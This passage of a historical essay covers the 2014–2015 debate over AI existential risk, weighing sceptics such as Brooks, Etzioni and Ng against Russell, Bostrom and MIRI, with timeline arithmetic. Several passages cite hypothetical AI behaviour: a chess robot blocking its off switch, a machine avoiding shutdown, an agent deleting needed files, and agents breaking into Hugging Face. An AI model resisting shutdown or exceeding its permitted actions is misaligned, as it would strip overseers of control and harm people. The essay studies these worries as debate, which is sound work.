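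The comparison assumes that the aliens are certainly coming and that the date is roughly known. Many AI researchers denied this about human-level machines. The comparison should persuade only readers who already accept the article's view of timing.

Moss (2014) noted on a Cambridge University website that three of the four authors, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes they praised. The Independent named only Hawking in its headline, as did much of the later coverage, although Russell was the only author who worked in AI.

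In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. According to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*, he compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man gave much of an argument in these remarks. Musk's comparison raised the worry about control, but a demon is malicious, unlike the machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared.

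### Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni

Three researchers with long careers in AI became the best-known people arguing the other side. None of them discussed how fast a machine would improve once it reached human level, so the table covers only the other three points of dispute.

| Researcher | Timing | Goals | Usefulness of work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | Most likely centuries away | An evil machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, which nobody knows how to build | Worrying about evil AI is "an immense waste of time" |
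| Yann LeCun | Very far off | An AI uprising is very unlikely | Researchers should still think about it and write guidelines |
| Oren Etzioni | Almost certainly not within 25 years | Intelligent programs do not form goals of their own | Not discussed |

Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He posted his reply to the warnings on 10 November 2014, and Robohub republished it the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that people were mistaking one real advance for the whole of intelligence. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but the program did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He also argued that deep learning did not give machines goals or wants.

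Brooks also did not think that faster computers would fill the gap. Aeroplanes had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common-sense facts as logical sentences, and no program could yet use them to reach even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would believe in a simulated human brain.

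Some of these examples no longer hold. Current language models can explain how cats, dogs and salamanders are related, and they acquired this ability largely through more data and computing power, which Brooks had expected to be insufficient. His point about hands has held up better, since robots still lag well behind people in ordinary physical work.

In discussing AI's goals, Brooks argued against the idea of a machine that intends harm, but the AI risk thinkers feared one that is indifferent to people. His own Roomba is indifferent in this way, since it does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. This does not matter in a vacuum cleaner, because it can do so little.

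Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. It found that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and that both groups tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises human-level AI in twenty years, but it is also a reason to doubt Brooks's own estimate of centuries. The study came from the AI risk side, and Brooks credited it to MIRI, although Armstrong worked at FHI.

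In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, LessWrong readers agreed with parts of Brooks's post despite its tone. One thought safety research was probably mostly premature. Another also expected AI in the far future but would not relax, because starting early improves the chances of success. A third agreed that nobody was likely to build an intentionally evil machine, and said this was exactly why Friendly AI was difficult.

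A few weeks later, Brooks responded when Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other intellectuals, asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people answered, according to Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) called "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, because people pack many different meanings into them. A person who can describe a photograph can usually do a hundred related things, so people credit a program that describes photographs with the same range.

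LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, worried most about exaggeration. He had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He called questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". But when someone asked him to clarify, he said that people still needed to think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising, and to design precautions. He compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which met before genetic engineering was in wide use. He added that Yoshua Bengio had written that there was quite a bit of time. LeCun accepted, at least in principle, some of the work the AI risk thinkers wanted, though he rejected their sense of danger.

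### The calculator and the asteroid

Etzioni, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, was running the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence by 2014. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute that year to concentrate on AI's benefits and, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, to counter some of the messages about its dangers. Etzioni published his reply to Musk and Hawking in December, and The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduced much of it.

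His main claim was that the fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator does not start calculations on its own, and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would not enter another quiz show on its own. Some programs, such as computer viruses, act on their own but are not intelligent. He thought people confused the two because they were afraid of becoming irrelevant.

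Yudkowsky and Omohundro could accept all of this, because the machines in their examples never choose their final goals. The chess robot blocks its off switch so that it can win the games its owner asked it to win. Etzioni had studied the same problem on a small scale. *The First Law of Robotics*, his 1994 paper with Daniel Weld, describes a software agent that is told to free disk space and deletes files its owner needs.

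SeekingEternity (2014), in *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, asked LessWrong members what they made of the article, and Luke Muehlhauser pointed out the 1994 paper. Another member, Kawoomba, attributed Etzioni's conclusion to "motivated cognition" and argued that a program which only answers questions is one loop of code away from a program that acts. A third, chaosmage, agreed about the loop but wrote that if this objection kept coming up, "we're not communicating very well". Chaosmage argued that calling critics biased would not persuade them, and that they should be given a careful argument that general intelligence leads to autonomy instead of stories about paperclips.

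Etzioni wrote that full artificial intelligence within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid that annihilates humanity. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any 25-year period is about one in four million. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the chance of human-level AI by 2024 at 10%. Etzioni may have meant the asteroid only as a figure of speech, but the comparison implies near-certainty about something his colleagues were very uncertain about.

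To support his view, he pointed to the weakness of existing programs. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quoted him as saying that they could not pass fourth-grade science tests. In 2019, his institute announced that its program Aristo had passed the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test.

In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AAAI fellows about when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of those who replied chose "more than 25 years". He took this to show that experts did not regard it as a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked about threats, and that Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They also noted that three quarters of the respondents thought superintelligence would come eventually. Subtracting the 67.5% leaves 7.5%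 who must have expected it within 25 years, a small but not negligible share. Etzioni replied that both sides agreed the risk should be judged by data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### The Edge discussion

On 14 November 2014, four days after Brooks's post, Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and invited comments of up to 500 words. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to what he saw as a religion built on top of the algorithms, in which a superior being arrives and takes power, but not to the algorithms themselves. He thought this myth led to overpromising and then to AI winters, and that it hid the people behind the machines, such as the millions of translators whose work makes automatic translation possible and who receive nothing for it.

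Lanier argued that fear of AI was misdirected, using the example of cheap drones that fly around killing people. He said it makes little difference whether terrorists, teenagers or an algorithm sends them out, because the harm comes from the drone. Muehlhauser replied in a note to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that this was like attributing human rule over the planet to our hands and not our intelligence. Lanier's example specifies the weapon in advance, so who directs it can't matter much. The AI risk thinkers were worried about a machine intelligent enough to find or build weapons that nobody had planned for.

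Of the eighteen people who commented, only Brooks and Russell had made their careers in AI research, and several of the others argued against claims that the AI risk thinkers did not make. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the fear rested on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI's case did not use it, and that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a drive to dominate is a product of primate evolution, and asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. Muehlhauser agreed, but he worried about a machine that seizes everything it can reach just to calculate more digits of pi.

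Russell's comment came later than the others. Besides repeating his example of Rutherford and Szilard, he admitted that people had made many unconvincing arguments for AI risk, including those from Moore's law and from machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. He thought most contributors were answering these. His own argument needed only a machine that makes very good decisions by the standard its designers gave it. If the result depends on many variables and the designers' standard mentions only some of them, the best solution will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program controls a factory's water supply:

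output = 3 × water used by the factory

water used by the factory + water left in the river = 100

Output is highest when the machine uses all 100 units of water and leaves the river dry. This happens without any hostility, because the objective omits the river, which needs the same water. An engineer who notices the omission can add a term for the river, so the danger comes from things nobody thinks to add, and it grows with the number of things the machine controls. Russell therefore stressed machines with access to the internet and most of our infrastructure.

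Russell wanted the field to change its aim from intelligence alone to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject. He did not want governments to regulate basic research. Goertzel's objection to proofs of friendliness applies to this aim too, but Russell's argument about variables doesn't depend on a proof, and any engineer could check it.

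Edge collected comments in a format that gave contributors little chance to answer one another. Pinker and Russell did not answer each other at length until the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

### The ITIF debate

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, hosted a discussion with speakers from both sides. The announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), presented a choice between two views, that such machines threaten the existence of mankind or that these fears are "hyperbolic nonsense". The speakers were Russell; Nate Soares of MIRI; Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who had been on the 2009 AAAI panel; Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech; and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president.

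The speakers disagreed less than the announcement had led people to expect. Soares said he did not want anyone to stop work on AI, FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals. Russell compared AI to climate change, where the damage can become irreversible before people act. Veloso was the most sceptical about timing. She said computers could be very good at single tasks such as chess, but she did not see anyone integrating all the abilities of a mind. She also said that every technology carries some danger, even a hair dryer, but the dispute was over whether AI's dangers are comparable to those of ordinary technologies.

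Arkin did not trust his own profession to handle the matter. "We are an arrogant crew," he said of AI researchers and roboticists, and he wanted policymakers and others involved. He suggested that applicants for American government research grants should explain the social implications of their work. Atkinson accused some of the speakers of Luddism, the wish to halt machines that change people's lives. He feared that apocalyptic talk would dry up research money, though the warnings had so far brought money into the field. That week Musk had given $7 million for research on the risks of AI, and Veloso was among those who received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, according to Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*.

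In ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), panelists estimated that superhuman machines were between 5 and 150 years away. They generally agreed that research should ensure that machines do what their designers intend, but they did not settle how hard that research would be or how much of it was needed.

### Hinton and Bostrom

In November 2015 The New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which describes a short conversation between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton at a Royal Society event on machine learning. Hinton, whose work on neural networks lay behind the recent advances, did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He nevertheless said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he went on with the research.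 Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he gave was a baby's control over its mother, which biology has wired in. He therefore agreed with sceptics such as Brooks that the machine was a long way off, but was at least as pessimistic as Bostrom about controlling it.

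Afterwards, only Hinton's estimate of when machines would become smarter than people changed much. On leaving Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. In August 2025 he returned to the comparison with a baby and its mother, and proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He was also a co-author, with Horvitz, of the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

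Bengio, whom LeCun had cited for the view that there was plenty of time, became publicly alarmed in 2023 and signed the same paper. LeCun did not change his mind, and in 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S.". Brooks did not change his mind either. In a list of dated predictions published in 2018, he said he did not expect to live to see a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

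### Alarmed outsiders and calm experts

Several publications presented the debate as one in which celebrities panicked and experts stayed calm. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", which stated that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence "now or in the future". The website Fusion imagined Andrew Ng, who had made the remark about overpopulation on Mars, putting his face in his hands at what Musk and Hawking had said. On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, asked what real ones thought, and quoted sceptics. Motherboard contrasted Musk and Hawking with Brooks and called his post an "internet suplex", after a wrestling throw.

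The framing was partly accurate, because the three celebrities were not experts and most of the researchers reporters called were not worried. But it left out Russell, an AI researcher who had signed the 2014 article with Hawking. People who used this framing also judged the claim by who made it, much as the AAAI panel had in 2009.

In the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, John Markoff (2015), who had reported on that panel, described the robots entered in a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. The robots all needed human operators, and they would have an hour to do eight tasks that a person could finish in ten minutes. Markoff treated this as a reality check on people who feared "self-aware machines out to do harm", though none of the remarks he quoted from Musk, Hawking and Gates mentions self-awareness. Slow robots are also little evidence about software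 that could act through computers and people.

His article also gives an example of why one bad year is a poor guide to the future. In DARPA's first race for driverless cars, in 2004, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a 150-mile course. A Stanford team won the race in 2005, and Google's self-driving car project grew out of it.

Two articles were less reassuring than their headlines. *Slate*'s "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" reported that computer scientists found Musk's concerns "not completely crazy", and it criticised the talk of demons for hindering the cooperation between scientists and policymakers that Musk himself wanted. CIO's report on the ITIF debate, *The Terminator question*, said scientists were playing down the risks, but it also quoted Russell's warning that a machine might avoid being shut down.

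### Scott Alexander's list

Scott Alexander responded to these stories on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 May 2015. He complained that journalists kept quoting the same few people, mainly Ng and LeCun, without asking whether other researchers disagreed. He made his own list, limited to well-cited professors and respected industry scientists who worked in AI or machine learning and had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk, or both. He named ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good.

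| Researcher | On timing | On danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | No date | Possibly "species-ending" |
| David McAllester | Perhaps within a couple of decades | "Incredibly dangerous" |
| Hans Moravec | Human level by 2040 | Welcomes robots as our heirs |
| Shane Legg | Human level in the mid-2020s | Serious risks from then on |
| Steve Omohundro | Perhaps soon | Dangerous drives by default |
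| Murray Shanahan | No date | Both a threat to human existence and an opportunity |
| Marcus Hutter | Perhaps this century | The value of an individual life may drop |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Within a few decades | Calls Russell's concerns reasonable |
| Richard Sutton | A significant chance within our lifetimes | The machines "will not be under our control" |
| Andrew Davison | Perhaps 20 to 30 years | Not "super-optimistic" |

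The stories had made the sweeping claim that real AI researchers were not worried, and Alexander's handful of counterexamples was enough to refute it. But the "and/or" makes the people on his list seem to agree more than they did. Moravec welcomed the prospect, and Davison's statement is mostly about how soon the singularity might come. Perhaps six of the ten had plainly warned of a catastrophe or a loss of control. Alexander also thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help, so the list came partly from the side it supported.

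One commenter, Harald K, compared the ten to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about a subject are more likely to study it. Alexander replied that people could not dismiss researchers as biased and also dismiss everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. He is right, but a sample selected for agreement is still a problem even if everyone in it is honest.

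He also made the more ambitious claim that the two camps scarcely disagreed. He wrote that both sceptics and believers thought a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems, and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Krakovna endorsed this on the Future of Life Institute's website. The claim fits LeCun's clarification and Horvitz's remark to NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. It also fits the open letter that followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". According to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell drafted the letter and thousands signed it.

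Alexander's account of the two camps does not fit Brooks, whom he left out and who thought such worry a waste of time. It does not fit MIRI very well either. Muehlhauser had written six months earlier that making advanced AI safe looked harder than managing climate change and would take decades, and that far more of the world's best minds should work on it. In 2012 he had wanted researchers to slow down work on AI's capabilities. Alexander made the camps seem to agree by choosing accommodating sceptics and making the believers' demands sound modest.

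He also relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, writing that on average "75% believe" superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years. The 75% was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share who believed it, and the most-cited authors gave a lower median.

Near the end of the post Alexander conceded "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He attributed them to disagreement about takeoff speed, since a hard takeoff would leave no time to do the work once the machines exist. He saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions on AI risk understood that possibility. His example was an expert on Marginal Revolution who had said that smart computers won't create their own goals, though that is a misunderstanding about goals rather than speed. By his account, the camps agreed about hiring a couple of bright people but disagreed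 about two of the four points that determine whether a couple would be enough.

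## Was Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars a good argument?

The sceptical remark from 2015 that people still quote is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and he was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He had also sat on the AAAI panel and attended its meeting at Asilomar, so he had encountered the question of machines escaping control six years before reporters asked him about it. The comparison explains well why he chose to work on something else. It is a much weaker argument that everyone else could wait too, because that follows only if the danger is certainly far away or early work on it would achieve nothing.

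### The remark and its versions

In a February 2015 interview with the website Fusion, Ng said he did not work "on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work "on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that in a few hundred years people may have colonised Mars and may be dying of pollution there, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and added, "I don't know." Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to the interview on 27 February, and Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the full text.

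Ng made the comparison again in March 2015 at an Nvidia conference. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a critical blog post, quotes that version, in which Ng distinguished intelligence from sentience and allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future". In a Quora answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*), he called the danger "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that people had not even landed on Mars. In March 2016 he told a San Francisco audience that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

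The change of wording from "turning evil" to "killer robots" mattered because the first phrase describes something that might happen to a machine's motives, while the second is also the common name for weapons that choose their own targets. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban such weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) cited Ng as a less concerned observer, with the added line that there would be "plenty of time to figure it out", but autonomous weapons do not require superintelligence.

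### What the AI risk thinkers disputed

Ng's answers contain four claims, and his opponents rejected only some of them.

| Ng's claim | What AI risk thinkers thought |
|---|---|
| The danger is hundreds of years away | It may be, but nobody can be confident of that |
| No path leads to it from today's software | Mostly true of the software of 2015 |
| A machine would have to be sentient to be dangerous | False |
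| Nobody can work on it productively yet | False, though they disagreed about which work was useful |

Few AI risk thinkers claimed that human-level AI was close. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which appeared weeks before the Fusion interview, quoted Bostrom's view that the most-cited researchers were too confident of an early date. The researchers' median estimate was a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2070. Bostrom thought even a 10% chance of it not arriving by 2100 might be too low. Stuart Armstrong of FHI kept a table of dated forecasts, and Slate Star Codex noted that the latest date in it was his own.

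AI risk thinkers objected to certainty that advanced AI was far off. Kaj Sotala, Armstrong's co-author on the study of 95 predictions, made this objection in a blog comment addressed to Brooks. MIRI used the example of a person in 1850 who has seen every attempt at heavier-than-air flight fail. That person can reasonably doubt that aeroplanes will exist within 60 years, but has no grounds for saying they are centuries away. MIRI admitted that with AI, people might instead be in the position of someone in 1750. Ng was more careful than Brooks because he said he did not know how far off advanced AI was, but his comparison persuades only people who already think it is centuries away.

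Ng and Russell both thought that human-level AI would need important new ideas. Ng thought it needed "significantly different algorithms". Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people did. In an interview with Quanta Magazine in April 2015, Russell described DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. It failed at games that require long plans, because it could not represent an action such as "unlock the door" and could plan only in single joystick moves. But he thought the field might need to solve only two or three problems of this kind to reach human-level AI. A researcher who sees no path to human-level AI may therefore be only two or three ideas away from one, and cannot tell how long those ideas will take to find.

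When the interviewer raised extinction, Ng answered that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience or consciousness. That answers the concern only if a machine must be sentient to be dangerous, which Ng never said outright. The philosopher John Searle made the argument openly in a review of Bostrom's book, writing that without consciousness a machine's malice could not be real. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, and his machines need no malice to be dangerous. Russell's example in the Quanta interview was a household robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and cooks the cat. The robot feels nothing about the cat and cooks it because its makers left something out of its goals.

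The comparison with Mars also relies on the assumption that AI would move slowly from human level to superintelligence. Overpopulation is gradual and easy to see coming. A colony of 1,000 people that grows by 2% a year takes about 700 years to reach a billion, and its government can track the population throughout. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first human-level machine, so most of the warning would have to come before that machine existed. Someone who expects a slow rise can fairly use the comparison, but has to argue for the slow rise first.

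### McCarthy's guess

John McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years for human-level AI, which McAllester liked to repeat, helps test how much the timing claim can prove. McCarthy agreed with Ng about commercial software. In slides from March 2004, he doubted that much research aimed at short-term payoff was "on any path to human-level AI", but he was sure that people would achieve it (McCarthy, 2004).

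Suppose, for illustration, that AI will certainly arrive between 5 and 500 years from now. The chance that it arrives within 50 years then depends on how a person spreads probability over that range.

every year equally likely: (50 − 5) / (500 − 5) = 45/495, about 9%

every proportional step equally likely: log(50/5) / log(500/5) = 1/2, or 50%

The second line gives the period from 5 to 50 years the same probability as the period from 50 to 500, because each is a tenfold increase. It suits someone who doesn't know whether to think in decades or centuries. Both lines fit McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years, but the second puts more than five times as much probability on the next 50 years as the first.

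How long the safety work takes matters as well. The table gives the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished.

| Years of work needed | When the work starts | Every year equally likely | Every proportional step equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | now | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | in 20 years | 5% | 39% |
| 40 | now | 7% | 45% |
| 40 | in 20 years | 11% | 54% |
| 100 | now | 19% | 65% |
| 100 | in 20 years | 23% | 69% |

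If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, waiting twenty years to start safety work always adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that the work finishes too late. If AI is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the time from now, the wait adds 24 points when the work takes ten years but only 4 when it takes a hundred, because work that long will probably be late anyway. MIRI illustrated the point about duration with a case where AI is 200 years away and safe AI is 250 years away, so the long wait for AI would be little comfort.

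The survey of the most-cited researchers is closer to the proportional reading. In 2013 their median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI within about 11 years and a 50% chance within about 37. The proportional reading gives 17% and 43% for those periods, and the year-by-year reading gives 1% and 6%. Only 29 people answered, so this is weak evidence, but the year-by-year reading requires surprising confidence from anyone who says that nobody knows.

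In the table, a year of work done now counts as much as a year done later, so the table doesn't help if Ng was right that early work is unproductive. If the first twenty years of effort would produce nothing usable, starting now is no better than waiting, however early AI arrives. His claim about productivity is therefore the strongest part of his case.

### Was there anything useful to do?

LessWrong members debated the comparison in a discussion titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, where "UFAI" means unfriendly AI. One reader thought Ng's statement "I don't know how to productively work on that" was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive", even for someone who had looked into the subject. The member who started the discussion replied that nobody could sensibly work on overpopulation on Mars, so the comparison made AI risk look ridiculous too. This member worried that it would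 push AI risk back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

Others tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. One thought that Ng was rejecting Hollywood's evil robots and the idea that advanced AI would arrive soon, whereas MIRI's dispute with experts was over whether great intelligence can be combined with any goal. Another replied that timing did matter, since LeCun, Bengio and Ng all relied on it in their arguments. A third objected to the word "evil", arguing that the danger comes from the gap between what programmers write and what they want.

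The sharpest sceptic there compared AI to fire, arguing that fire burned people but nobody concluded that humanity should stop using it until someone had proved it safe. A reader answered that fire does not improve itself, and that the precaution would make sense on a planet covered in dry forest. The sceptic asked whether the reader realised that this was "a totally hypothetical scenario". The disagreement is again about speed and control, and neither the comparison with fire nor the one with Mars can settle it.

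Russell suggested research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what they are trying to achieve. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning and then look happy should infer that people value coffee in the morning. Ng knew the method well, because he and Russell had published algorithms for it in 2000, and he later used related techniques to teach model helicopters to fly stunts. Companies now train chatbots with a related method, which estimates what people want from their judgements of the answers. So in 2015 researchers could already do some work that bore on the danger, and that work was also useful in ordinary engineering.

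Some evidence also supports Ng. MIRI quoted Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist, who said that security usually trails new capabilities because researchers don't find it interesting to secure a capability until somebody has shown that it is possible. MIRI used this to argue for a head start, but it also suggests that it is hard to secure something that does not exist yet. Legg, who feared AI far more than Ng did, had told Kruel something similar.

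Ng supported preparing early for technology he could picture. In 2016 he suggested that construction workers carry Wi-Fi beacons so that future self-driving cars could detect them. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and proposed introducing a basic income, or paying people to study, in advance. He also wrote on Quora that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policy makers to misallocate resources. He gave no figures, and the research grants funded largely by Musk's donation in 2015 totalled only about $7 million, compared with the billions spent each year on making AI more capable.

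### Russell's counter-comparisons

Russell answered this kind of scepticism in July 2015, when he told the journal *Science* that people who say we may never reach human-level AI are like drivers heading straight for a cliff and hoping to run out of gas. Gray (2015) reported the interview in *'Artificial Intelligence is as dangerous as NUCLEAR WEAPONS'*. The analogy applies to people who think human-level AI may never arrive, but Ng had not said that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a version of Russell's analogy.

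Russell replied to the claim about distance in December 2018, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 75 years, people would certainly be doing something about it. Few researchers, he said, thought AI would take longer than that, though he guessed that Brooks and perhaps Ng did. He saw no basis for "thousands of years", although he expected AI to take longer than the 40 to 50 years he gave as his colleagues' median. He also estimated that around half a dozen breakthroughs were still needed, more than he had estimated in 2015, though he was now talking about superhuman AI.

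Fridman made the best objection to the asteroid comparison, which is that everyone knows what an asteroid will do, but nobody can say exactly how AI would go wrong. Russell called this a reasonable point. The comparison shows that a distant danger can't always wait, but it doesn't answer Ng's doubt that work on AI risk would be productive, because people know roughly how to deflect an asteroid.

In 2019 Russell answered Ng by name. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which comes from his book *Human Compatible*, replies that a long-term risk can still be a reason for concern now. In the book he also revised the comparison. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were spending heavily to build more capable AI. He thought a closer match would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering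 what people would breathe there. This is his best reply, because it includes what Ng's comparison leaves out, that the people who dismissed the danger as remote were working to bring the technology closer.

### Ng since 2016, and the timing claim now

Ng and LeCun publicly opposed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a talk at Stanford that summer, Ng said AI that can do anything a person can was perhaps 30 to 50 years away, or longer. This does not strictly retract his 2015 remark, which gave a timescale only for AI turning evil, but few people would now say the underlying technology is centuries away.

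By October 2023 he was also accusing large companies of spreading fear of extinction because regulation would hurt their open-source competitors, an argument that Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Ng Says Threat of AI Causing Human Extinction Is Overblown* summarises. Companies can have that motive even if the danger is real. In December 2023 he described an experiment in his newsletter. He gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and told it that people were the main cause. GPT-4 never used the function and proposed things like a publicity campaign. That is some evidence against the crudest version of the genie story, but the experiment did not test Yudkowsky's worry about machines strong enough to stop depending on human approval.

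In January 2026 Ng complained that AGI had become a term of hype and proposed a test for it, in which a machine must do several days of skilled work at a computer as well as a professional. He still thought AGI's promoters exaggerated, but by then he was discussing how to recognise it.

Only some of Ng's reasons for expecting a long wait have held up. On Quora he had written that AI's progress depended on labelled data, that he hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, and that nobody could predict when it would come. Within about four years, language models that learned from unlabelled text were writing fluent essays. As he observed of translation, programs still need far more text than a person does, but they now translate well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of the deep learning that Ng was building into products when he said he saw no path from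 it to harm of this kind. People could call the break-in dangerous without first establishing that the agents were sentient.

Forecasts have also changed. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, only 32 and 101 years after the Fusion interview.

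## How far did each group go to reach the other?

Ng and Russell answered each other through reporters and podcast hosts. Others in the two groups made direct contact by inviting, writing to or citing people on the other side. The table lists the main attempts from 2006 to 2015.

| Date | Who approached whom | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit | Brooks, Norvig and Thrun all spoke at Summits over the years |
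| September 2007 | The institute invited Brooks and Norvig to that year's Summit | Both came and argued against a sudden singularity |
| 2008–2009 | AAAI chose 25 researchers for its panel | Nobody from an AI risk organisation took part |
| By November 2009 | Yudkowsky and Norvig talked | They discussed an AI's goals more than its speed |
| 2009 | The institute invited Chalmers to the Summit | He wrote a journal article that drew 26 commentaries |
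| 2009 | Russell and Norvig discussed Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro in their textbook | The ideas reached students at some 1,200 universities |
| 2011 | FHI held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford | A Google researcher praised Yudkowsky |
| 2010–2012 | Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell examined the institute | He declined to recommend it, and its director conceded many of his points |
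| From 2011 | Kruel emailed researchers | 37 people answered |
| From November 2012 | The institute invited mathematicians to workshops | They drafted papers on logic and self-reference |
| August 2013 | Russell put Sandberg of FHI on a panel at IJCAI | The panel held a short, cordial discussion |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute brought both groups to Puerto Rico | Thousands signed the open letter that followed |
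| January 2015 | MIRI sent a paper to a workshop at AAAI's annual conference | The workshop accepted it |

### The Singularity Summits

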